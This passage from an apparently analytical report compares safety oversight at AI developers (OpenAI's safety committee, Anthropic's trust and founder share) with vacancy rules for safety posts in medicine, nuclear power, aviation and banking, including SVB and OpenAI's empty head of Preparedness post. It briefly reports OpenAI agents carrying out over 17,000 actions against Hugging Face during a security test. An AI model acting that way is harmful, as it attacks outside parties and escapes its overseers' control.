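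The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a weakness in how the committee gets information. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security test on 27 June, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they receive about safety. If nobody showed those directors the June warning, he had no automatic right to see it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

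#### GPT-6 Astra

The committee's most important decision so far probably concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had designated the model's cyber capabilities as Critical without first updating its framework, so the committee had no written standard to apply.

If the approval right works as the California agreement describes, the committee must have cleared the release or let it go ahead when it could have stopped it. Clearing it may well have been reasonable, because OpenAI had restricted Astra's access to networks and tools during development and strengthened the protection of its weights. But Not For Private Gain complained shortly before the release that these measures were being improvised, and outsiders cannot check whether the committee judged them sufficient or had no standard to judge them by. A short published statement of what the committee reviewed,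 what it asked for and who disagreed would help a great deal, and need not reveal how to attack anything.

#### Paul Christiano

In the same month, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

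That makes him more independent. He can hear what the company's directors hear without sharing responsibility for its profits. He also appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general required, with over a month to spare. (California's agreement refers to a "current" director, so a pedant might object that a newcomer does not count.)

Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee means the government can no longer use him to judge the safety of frontier models, which few people are able to do. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will now recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

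### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body with power over who sits on the company's board, but not over releases. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents the public. Anthropic thought this was too weak by itself, so it created the trust in 2023.

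Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that earn nothing but let it elect directors. At first it could elect one of five, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for its stock-market listing, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

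The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. Nor can they dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as a spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. To stop a release against management's wishes, they would have to go through the board:

1. The trustees learn of the planned release and decide that it is too dangerous.
2. They try to persuade the directors they elected.
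3. If that fails, they remove those directors and elect others.
4. The new majority orders the chief executive to stop, or replaces him.

This could take weeks, and the model might be released by then. The trust is better suited to changing a company's direction over several years. It has some influence over particular decisions because it helps approve and review Risk Reports, but that role comes from a company policy that the board can change.

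#### What the listing documents added

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust. A later draft added a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared the drafts, notes that the share has no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

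The founders use this share to elect the directors not chosen by the trust. The share also protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want faster launches. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

Anthropic's trust is less protected from the company's founders. When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the new documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through another class of shares, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He thinks the founders will run Anthropic for as long as enough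 of them stay, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

If thezvi is right, Anthropic's rules allow roughly the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 to defeat the trust by a vote. A trust that provoked nearly all the staff would probably lose anyway, and a vote under known rules does less damage than a mass resignation. But the founders include people whose judgement the trust is supposed to check: the chief executive, the president and Jared Kaplan, who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

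They also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some options, worth around $18 billion at the middle of the expected price range. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. This considerably reduces the personal temptation, but someone who wants to give $14 billion to good causes may still want the share price to hold up.

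Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to weigh money against safety, because they must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. In the example above, a director who gives everyone equal weight would accept an accident risk of up to 10 per cent (200 ÷ 2,000). A director who gives shareholders' gains and losses ten times as much weight would accept up to 29 per cent (1,100 ÷ 3,800), and could still claim to have balanced all three.

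Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies routinely need outside approval to sell a product, but running Novartis may limit the time he can give the committee.

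### Boards with nothing above them

Most companies have no nonprofit or trust above the board. Their directors can still refuse a launch or set up a safety committee. But they answer to shareholders, who gain from launches and bear only part of the harm. Whoever controls the shareholder votes can replace the directors.

Meta's directors need Mark Zuckerberg's agreement to stay in office. The Straits Times reports that shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings while the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. A stronger board might not have acted sooner, but it too would have depended on Zuckerberg to stay in office. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, similarly concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public.

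| What directors need | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Board with nothing above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The chair sees what the company's directors see | Receives Risk Reports and management's decisions | Mostly what management presents |
| Authority to stop a release | Yes | Only indirectly, by changing the board | Yes, by instructing the chief executive |
| Its own advisers | No staff known in September 2026 | Can request an outside review of a Risk Report | Can hire some if it wants |
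| Ability to survive a conflict | State officials must hear of changes to its authority; untested | Founders and employees together can reportedly overrule it | Depends on who controls the votes |

OpenAI's safety committee has by far the strongest formal power to stop a particular launch. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business, since they neither own shares in the company nor run it, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's corporate board. I would rather rely on OpenAI's committee to stop a dangerous release the week before launch, and on Anthropic's trust if a board had gradually stopped caring about safety. Neither body has yet had to overrule a determined chief executive in public.

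### Part-time directors and launch schedules

If OpenAI releases a major model every 110 days, a director who spends one day a week on the company has about 16 working days between releases. That is enough time to read a good deal, but the important evidence tends to arrive at the end. OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days to test GPT-4o, and a director working one day a week would have worked on one or two of those days.

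Expertise helps only partly. Kolter and Christiano can follow technical arguments that most directors could not, but if the other members simply defer to them, the committee is no better than its two experts.

Directors can question a release decision without repeating the tests. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not need to understand rubber seals to ask whether any engineer had objected. A committee could require every release file to include the strongest written case against release, signed by the person who holds that view, and then speak to that person without the chief executive in the room. This would take an afternoon, and it would have given the committee in M's case the information it lacked.

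Part-time directors are much better off with a power of approval than with a veto, because a launch that needs their approval has to wait until they finish their review. Kolter's account of models delayed by requests for more data suggests that OpenAI's committee has something close to a power of approval.

The committee could also get help fairly easily. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and model access it reasonably requires, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Five full-time analysts reporting to Kolter would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the outside assessors who arrived in November could send him their findings before management sees them.

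Even a well-staffed committee would be too slow for some decisions. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in one weekend. The attack would have been over before four directors could arrange a meeting, so somebody on duty has to have the power to cut off a running model.

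## Rules for an unfilled safety post in regulated industries

When no engineer is on duty, nobody can use the duty engineer's power to cut off a running model. If people resign, fall ill or lose their jobs, their powers do not pass to anyone automatically. A launch that needs the post-holder's approval has to wait while the post is empty, but it can go ahead if the post-holder only has a veto. A company with no rule for vacancies has therefore still chosen one of these outcomes, probably without noticing.

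Regulators in medicine, nuclear power, aviation and finance have mostly decided deliberately what happens when a safety post is empty. Some rules stop the activity until a qualified person fills the post. Others let it continue as long as the company reports the vacancy, or allow a deputy to do the job for a limited time. A few require the post but don't cover vacancies. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) went without a chief risk officer for about eight months under a rule of this last kind.

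### Stopping the activity

If a European medicine maker's only Qualified Person resigns, the company can keep making and testing medicines, but it cannot sell the new batches because only a Qualified Person can certify them. The law gives no grace period, so the company must hold those batches until it finds another Qualified Person and completes whatever registration or approval its country requires.

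This gives the company a strong reason to employ a second Qualified Person without being ordered to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sells €200,000 of medicine a day, that its only Qualified Person leaves without warning once every five years, and that finding a replacement takes 60 days. Each gap holds up €12 million of sales, or €2.4 million a year on average. Even if the company later recovers nine-tenths of those sales, it loses €240,000 a year, which could well exceed the cost of employing a second Qualified Person.

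American nuclear plants have a similar rule that applies to whole shifts. In 1983 the NRC published 10 CFR 50.54(m), which requires a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times, to deal with emergencies as well as normal running. At a site with one running reactor, the minimum is two senior operators and two operators. A senior operator must be in the control room, and a licensed person must be at the controls. Plants' licence conditions typically let a shift run one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, if the plant immediately starts looking for a replacement.

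To keep four licensed operators on shift for all 168 hours of the week, the plant needs about 17 of them if each works 40 hours (168 × 4 ÷ 40 = 16.8), before allowing for holidays, illness and training. If one resigns, colleagues with the same licence can cover the shifts. But a bank has only one chief risk officer, and the people immediately below may lack the experience to take over.

A plant can ask for an exemption from the minimum numbers, and the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* covers such requests. Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 rules follow a staffing plan that the regulator approves for each design. According to the eCFR, they must keep to that plan until they have shut down permanently and removed the fuel from the reactor vessel. A temporary shutdown does not end the duty, because the fuel still produces heat and somebody has to watch it. Stopping is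 a good response to a vacancy only if the stopped state is safe. Tablets can wait in a warehouse, although patients may run short of them, but a reactor that has been switched off still needs operators.

A company that would lose money while the post is empty has reason to keep a deputy, but it is also tempted to appoint someone in name only. A medicine maker that cannot sell anything until it fills the post has good reason to hire the first person with the right degree and two years' experience, and perhaps to prefer someone known for signing quickly. A small manufacturer may use a contractor who serves several firms and comes in when there are batches to certify. The contractor may be excellent, but the manufacturer can choose not to renew the contract if they refuse batches too often. The register does not show how long the signer spent on the records.

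### Reporting the vacancy and carrying on

An American airline can keep flying with one of its five required management posts vacant. It must report "any vacancy in any position listed" to the FAA within 10 days, according to the current eCFR. The rule sets no limit on how long the post may then stay empty. The FAA tried to address this in its guidance to inspectors, *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012).

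Under this guidance, the airline's letter should name the vacant post and explain how the airline will deal with it. The simplest solution is to appoint an employee who meets the requirements and send the FAA their résumé. The airline can also ask for either of the FAA's usual exceptions, which allow it to appoint a candidate with comparable experience or to operate without the post, but the FAA will not waive a required licence.

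If the airline can do none of these within 10 days, it has to explain why. The vacancy should last only as long as the airline reasonably needs to fill it, which the FAA put at 10 to 60 days based on what airlines were already doing. This is a weak basis for a limit, because the limit loosens whenever airlines become slower to fill posts. The notice expired in May 2013, and the agency planned to move its contents into the standing instructions for inspectors.

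An FAA office that is unhappy with an airline's answer can refuse a candidate who needs special permission, propose a fine or, in a serious case, move to suspend or revoke the airline's certificate. None of these steps happens automatically after 60 days, so someone has to decide to take them.

It makes sense to let an airline keep flying while one of these posts is vacant. The captain and dispatcher still sign every release, so a missing director of safety hardly changes the risk to the next day's flights. The harm builds up slowly, as staff reports go unread and nobody orders the next audit. Because the harm is slow, both the airline and the regulator find it easy to put off dealing with the vacancy.

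Australia gives airlines less time. Under Part 119 of its Civil Aviation Safety Regulations, an airline must report when it learns that a key manager is likely to be unable to do the job for more than 35 days. It has three days to report if someone else has authority to stand in, and 24 hours if nobody does, which is when the regulator most needs to know. The rule covers a safety manager on long sick leave, whose post an American airline might not count as vacant.

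An airline can leave a required post empty for a long time before the regulator takes forceful action. In April 2000, just over two months after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California, FAA inspectors examined the airline and found vacancies in required management posts, including a long one for director of maintenance. In June the agency proposed to suspend the airline's authority to carry out heavy maintenance. The airline submitted a plan to correct the faults, and the FAA let it keep the authority.

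The threat got results within weeks, but we can't tell whether the vacancy alone would have provoked it, because the inspectors had also found that staff were not following maintenance procedures and that quality control was ineffective. Nobody has shown that the lack of a director caused the crash. The case does suggest that a regulator may not treat an empty post as urgent until there is an accident or a long list of other faults.

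### A deputy for a limited time

European airlines have to arrange cover for their nominated managers in advance. Under the official guidance on ORO.AOC.135, the airline should make sure that supervision continues when one of these managers is away, but there is no set limit on how long the cover can last. Staff therefore know whose instructions to follow as soon as an absence begins, though the deputy could still be in place a year later.

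British financial regulators set a time limit on temporary cover for senior posts. Senior managers at banks and insurers, including chief risk officers, normally need a regulator's approval before they start. The 12-week rule lets someone without approval fill in when an absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026, this cover could last up to 12 weeks in any 12 months, and within that time the firm had to find a candidate, submit an application and get a decision.

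The 12-week timetable was tight. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, took a median of 62 days to decide such cases in the winter of 2024–25, so a firm with a typical case had about 22 of its 84 days to find somebody. The law allowed the PRA three months, longer than the full 12 weeks.

The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) changed the deadline with effect from 24 April 2026. A firm now has 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and temporary cover can continue while the regulator decides. The median decision time had fallen to 28 days by early 2026, so temporary cover could last about 16 weeks in a typical case and about 25 in a slow one. The FCA, the other main financial regulator, also revised its 12-week rule (*Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*, 2026).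 The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to shorten the statutory deadline for decisions, which would reduce the longest periods of temporary cover.

Several firms had asked for 24 to 26 weeks. The PRA refused because it thought a longer period would come to seem normal and weaken firms' planning for departures. A slow regulatory decision can now lead to a gap almost as long, but the firm must choose a candidate by week 12, so it cannot use the extra time to delay the search.

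The PRA accepts use of the rule after a sudden illness, a departure over poor performance, or a manager's move to a competitor when the firm does not want them to work their notice. It does not accept its use for a vacancy that the firm could have prepared for, which presumably rules out a retirement announced a year ahead.

#### The standing of a stand-in

Since April 2026, people who fill in under the 12-week rule have had to follow the same conduct rules as approved senior managers, and firms must report breaches. One respondent to the consultation thought it unreasonable to judge a temporary appointee by the standard for a permanent one. The PRA replied that it already considers how long someone has been in the job when it decides whether they took reasonable steps.

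These rules give a stand-in a personal reason to refuse something dangerous, but leave them in a weak position to do it. An acting risk officer may want the permanent job and need the chief executive's support to get it. Another may expect to return in a month to working for the managers whose plans they have just blocked. Colleagues who dislike a refusal can also wait for the next person to hold the post. Three respondents wanted firms to be allowed to give stand-ins prescribed responsibilities, the duties that a firm must assign to a particular senior manager. The PRA did not adopt this, so a stand-in can do most of the job while somebody else keeps the formal responsibility.

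### Silicon Valley Bank

The American rule for large banks requires a chief risk officer but makes no provision for a vacancy. Under the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, a company with at least $100 billion of assets must appoint an officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees risk limits across the company and reports directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least quarterly. The section sets no deadline for replacing an officer who leaves and does not assign the reports to anyone in the meantime.

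SVB, which specialised in technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. By early 2022 the bank and its supervisors had concluded that its chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The chief executive said in February that he meant to replace the officer, who left the post in April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the bank's failure, the search lasted until December. Fortune (2023), citing a company filing, reported that the bank appointed the successor in January 2023.

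A gap of eight months is not extraordinary. Clifford Rossi, a former chief risk officer of Citigroup's consumer lending group, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his post had been empty for eight months before he took it in 2007. Charles Elson, a retired professor of corporate governance, told the same publication that a bank without someone in this role was like an aeroplane without a pilot. SVB was closer to an airline without a director of safety, because aviation law lets such an airline keep flying but does not let an aeroplane take off without a pilot.

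#### Who did the work

A committee of senior risk officers ran SVB's risk management during the search. The bank had hired risk officers with experience of large banks, but in August 2022 supervisors noted that many of the committee's members were new and "still completing baseline assessments". A committee can share out a missing officer's work fairly easily, but it is less obvious which member should raise objections with the chief executive.

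At the end of August, the bank's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October management changed two of the test's assumptions, which cut the estimated need by about $13 billion but gave the bank no more cash. The Federal Reserve concluded that changing a model's assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. An established risk officer should have challenged the change, although the previous one might not have. Management had made a similar change to its deposit model in April.

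#### What the supervisors did

SVB's supervisors knew about the vacancy and much of the weakness around it. On 31 May 2022 they ordered the bank to deal immediately with ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit, and in August they downgraded its ratings. They could also have cited the missing risk officer as a violation. After consulting staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, they decided not to, because the bank was actively looking for someone with the right experience. (The standards applied to SVB only from 1 July, so the post was already empty when the rule took effect.)

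That decision was understandable, since a formal violation cannot produce a qualified candidate and might have hurried the bank into a poor appointment. But according to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank's weaknesses were serious enough that supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action with temporary controls, such as tighter limits on risk, additional reports to the board or an independent review. Such controls suit a vacancy because they apply however long recruitment takes. The review also found that supervisors sometimes gave the bank credit for progress when they should have measured how far it still fell short, and it gave the vacancy as an example.

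#### The vacancy and the collapse

The vacancy coincided with serious failures of risk management, but nobody has shown that it caused SVB's collapse. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes the collapse to several factors. The bank relied on customers from a few connected industries, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. It had grown very fast and invested much of its depositors' money in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose.

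SVB made several of its worst decisions before the post fell empty. In March 2022, while its outgoing chief risk officer was still in the post, it began removing the hedges that protected it against rising interest rates. It had also exceeded one of its own limits on interest-rate risk for years. At the end of 2022, the securities it planned to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than their book value, a gap almost as large as its entire capital of $15.5 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers asked to withdraw $42 billion. The state closed the bank the next day, with requests for another $100 billion waiting. By then the new risk officer had been in the job for two to three months.

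The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* ties the failure directly to the board and senior management, and mentions a director who told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Directors with that attitude might well have ignored a capable risk officer. Such an officer might still have made it harder to change the stress test in October, but by then interest rates had been rising for months and the bank already held the securities.

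Under the current British rule, a bank whose risk officer left in April 2022 would have had to apply by July for approval of a successor, even an interim one. One accountable person would probably have been in charge before October, which would have been better than a committee of newcomers. But the bank would have had to find a suitable person within 12 weeks, and SVB took about eight months.

### The rules side by side

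Most of these rules allow penalties, but only a rule that stops the activity takes effect without a regulator deciding to act. The "penalty" column therefore lists the actions a regulator may take, which can differ considerably from the actions it takes in practice.

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Cover | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines | No Qualified Person available | None; certification stops at once | Another Qualified Person | The company cannot sell the batch; authorities can suspend its licence |
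| US reactors | Too few licensed operators on shift | Typically two hours, for one unexpected absence | Another licensed operator | Fine or an order to shut down |
| US airlines | Vacancy in a required post | 10 days to notify; no fixed limit on the vacancy | A qualified employee, or someone the FAA accepts | Fine, or suspension or loss of the certificate |
| Australian airlines | Key manager unable to act for more than 35 days | 24 hours to notify, or three days with cover | A person with authority to stand in | Fine |
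| EU airlines | Nominated manager absent | No fixed number | Deputy arranged in advance | Limits on the certificate, or its suspension |
| British finance | Temporary or reasonably unforeseen absence | 12 weeks to apply, then up to three months for a decision | A stand-in without approval, bound by the conduct rules | Fine or other discipline for the firm or the individual |
| Large US banks | No chief risk officer | None stated | None stated | Supervisors can cite a violation; at SVB they chose not to |

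## Unfilled and interim safety posts at AI developers

OpenAI went without a head of Preparedness, the person who leads its work on catastrophic risks, for longer than the roughly eight months Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer. OpenAI kept releasing models while the post was vacant, and other staff did much of the work.

### OpenAI's head of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 it moved him to a job researching AI reasoning. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the move came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman with questions about safety. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work.

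Kaur and Biswas reported in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the team "in the meanwhile". A researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, was to manage much of the work. Weng left the company that November. Candela gave up the job the following March to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete learned of his move from a LinkedIn post he wrote three weeks later.

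| Date | Change | Who then led Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI reassigns Madry | Candela and Weng |
| November 2024 | Weng leaves OpenAI | Candela |
| About 24 March 2025 | Candela moves to healthcare | Nobody with the title |
| 27 December 2025 | Altman advertises the post | Nobody with the title |
| 3 February 2026 | Altman announces Dylan Scandinaro | Scandinaro |
| End of July 2026 | Scandinaro reportedly moves to other work | Unclear |

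The gap in OpenAI's head of preparedness post lasted about 18 months if it began when Madry left, and a little over ten months if it began when Candela left. Press reports tend to imply the longer figure. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025), for example, still named Madry as the previous head in December 2025. The shorter figure is fairer to OpenAI, because Candela ran the team and described himself on LinkedIn as its former head.

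OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model in December 2024, while Candela was in charge. Nobody had the title when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 or GPT-5 that August.

#### Who did the work

Models may still be checked while a safety post is unfilled. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months, starting before Candela left. The spokesperson said she decided which precautions were needed, based on the evaluations. Several other teams shared the rest of the Preparedness work.

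Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also responsible for testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. OpenAI therefore had at least two senior people doing parts of the job throughout the ten months.

It is less clear whether anyone coordinated the parts. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. The employee may have been describing a time before the vacancy, but four separate teams can easily leave the job of tracking promises to each other when no single head is responsible for it.

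OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on the day Candela announced his move, without a safety report, so outsiders couldn't use one to find out who had reviewed the model. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, while Candela was still in charge, so the vacancy may not explain the missing GPT-4.1 report.

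The same caution applies to the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI rewrote that April. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the new version quietly dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Candela had been closely involved in preparing it, so the omission cannot simply be put down to his absence.

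#### What the post could decide

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the advertised duties of the head of Preparedness included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. But the head's work only informed the chief executive's decisions, and no release needed the head's sign-off.

This explains why OpenAI could leave the post empty for so long. The post resembled an airline's director of safety more than a medicine maker's Qualified Person. If the April 2025 framework had required the head to approve each release, OpenAI would probably have filled the post before releasing GPT-5.

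#### The search and the appointment

On 27 December 2025, Altman advertised the post on X at $555,000 a year plus equity and warned that it would be stressful. He announced the appointment 38 days later, on 3 February. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) identified the new head as Dylan Scandinaro.

Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff and was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said the two would work closely on changes across the company.

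The public search was quick, but nine months passed between Candela's move and the advertisement. OpenAI may have spent some of that time looking privately. It may also have thought the new arrangement made a head unnecessary, then changed its mind as its models improved. Altman gave some support to the second explanation when he wrote that the company had good ways of measuring capabilities but now needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse them.

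Scandinaro soon left the post. The Financial Times reported that he moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but its denial, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), did not mention a head of Preparedness, so the post may have been empty again or may no longer have existed.

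The timing was awkward because OpenAI was rewriting its framework again by mid-August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power its work required. Somebody has to justify an increase like that to researchers who want the computers for experiments, and a head of Preparedness would have been an obvious person to do it.

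Short tenures may be as much of a problem as vacancies. Madry, Candela and Scandinaro each led the team for about six to nine months. If a major model appears every 110 days, each was in post for roughly two releases. By comparison, the director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years. A regulator that checked only for vacancies would have found no problem during any of the three tenures, even though each head had little time to learn from one release before preparing for the next.

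### The interim head of safety systems

OpenAI's head of safety systems has a broader job, which under Heidecke also included training models to behave as intended. He joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng in 2024. On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that he was leaving as OpenAI moved its safety teams into research. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams there, became interim head, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

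Reports differed on whether OpenAI would keep the post. The Next Web said that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor. Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, said that Mia Glaese, an executive in charge of both research and safety, would replace the role. An interim appointment makes more sense if OpenAI meant to keep the post.

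The word "interim" soon disappeared from descriptions of Jain's role. On 18 August, 39 days after WIRED's report, OpenAI's spokesperson called her "our head of safety". In early September Business Standard described her as the person who oversees safety, and by the end of the month ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* called her "head of safety systems". It is unclear whether OpenAI formally confirmed her in the post or people stopped using the longer title.

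OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month Jain took over, but nothing suggests that the change of head contributed, and the first warning signs came before it.

Jain's first weeks were a severe test of an interim appointment. By mid-August OpenAI had paused some of its training and decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Her interim title could have made it harder for her to object, as it can for a stand-in at a bank. OpenAI did slow down, but we don't know who ordered it, so we can infer little about Jain's influence.

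A company can also lose an important safety worker without a senior post falling vacant. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A rule that covered only the head of Preparedness and the head of safety systems would not have applied to his departure, even though someone else now has to write those reports.

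### When the person who signs is away

OpenAI's framework almost has a rule for absences, because it lets the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision. Microsoft's 2025 framework also let executive officers use delegates, so neither company has to delay a release because one executive is ill. But OpenAI's chief executive could in principle designate the head of product, whereas a medicine maker can't choose so freely when its Qualified Person is away.

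Anthropic's policy has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions jointly. This seems to mean that if the officer resigned suddenly, new decisions would have to wait for a successor. The question did not arise publicly in 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish. Any wait might be short, but if the company can appoint a new officer quickly, it can also choose one who is likely to sign off.

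Google DeepMind and Meta have relied on groups, which can usually continue after one member leaves. But a group could lose its only specialist in biological weapons and still have enough members to approve a response plan or a model. In 2025, xAI planned to give each main risk its own owner, so losing one person could leave a whole category of risk unattended until the company named a replacement.

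Board seats can also stay empty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect directors, but that right does not by itself set a deadline for filling a seat. OpenAI had a deadline for its second Foundation-only director, and Paul Christiano joined before it passed. The Foundation might have appointed him without a deadline, but having one meant outsiders knew when the appointment would be overdue.

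### OpenAI's vacancy under other industries' rules

The table shows what four of the rules from other industries would have required if the head of Preparedness had been a mandatory post, counting first from Madry's reassignment and then from Candela's move. The estimates of how many models would have been delayed assume one major release every 110 days.

| Rule | If the vacancy began in July 2024 | If it began in March 2025 |
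|---|---|---|
| Stop (EU medicines) | No releases for 18 months; about five models delayed | No releases for ten months; about three models delayed |
| Notify (US airlines) | Report within 10 days; fill the post by about mid-September 2024 | Report by 3 April 2025; fill the post by about 23 May |
| Time-limited cover (British finance, current rule) | Apply for approval of a successor by about 10 October 2024 | Apply by about 16 June 2025 |
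| Post required, no deadline (large US banks) | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The stop rule would have seriously harmed OpenAI only if the company had left the post empty for months. Unable to release anything, OpenAI would have started recruiting at once. If the search had taken the same 38 days, starting when Candela left, it would have ended on 1 May 2025. GPT-4.1 would have come out 17 days late, and GPT-5 on time. OpenAI could have avoided that delay by having a second qualified signer, as medicine makers do. Agarwal might well have met the standard.

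Under the airline rule, OpenAI could have continued releasing models. If a post on X counts as telling the regulator, OpenAI would have met the 10-day limit in July 2024, because Altman announced Madry's move there within about a week, though after the press had the story. It would have missed the limit in 2025, because Candela's move became public after three weeks, through his own LinkedIn page. The 60-day limit for filling the post comes from guidance, so OpenAI might have got longer by giving a good reason.

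Under rules like those for airlines, OpenAI could also have asked a regulator for permission to operate without the post. Its spokesperson gave Obsolete roughly the explanation that such a request would contain. The regulator could have asked who combined the teams' findings and refused permission if the answer was poor, whereas in practice OpenAI had to satisfy only its own leadership.

The British rule would have required OpenAI to choose a candidate within 12 weeks, although a slow decision could have left a stand-in in the post until September 2025, a month after GPT-5. That assumes the regulator would have allowed temporary cover at all. A strict supervisor might have required OpenAI to get a successor approved before moving Madry, because the company ordered the transfer itself and could hardly have called it unexpected.

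The rule for large American banks would have changed the least, because OpenAI could have waited ten months and still argued that it was looking for the right person. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors accepted that argument from the bank.

All these rules also depend on the post continuing to exist. If Scandinaro left a vacancy at the end of July 2026, the British deadline for proposing a successor would have been about 23 October. There would have been no vacancy, and so no deadline, if OpenAI instead abolished the post and divided its duties among research leaders. An American airline would need the FAA's permission to make the same change to its director of safety post.

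## What laws and agreements require of AI developers

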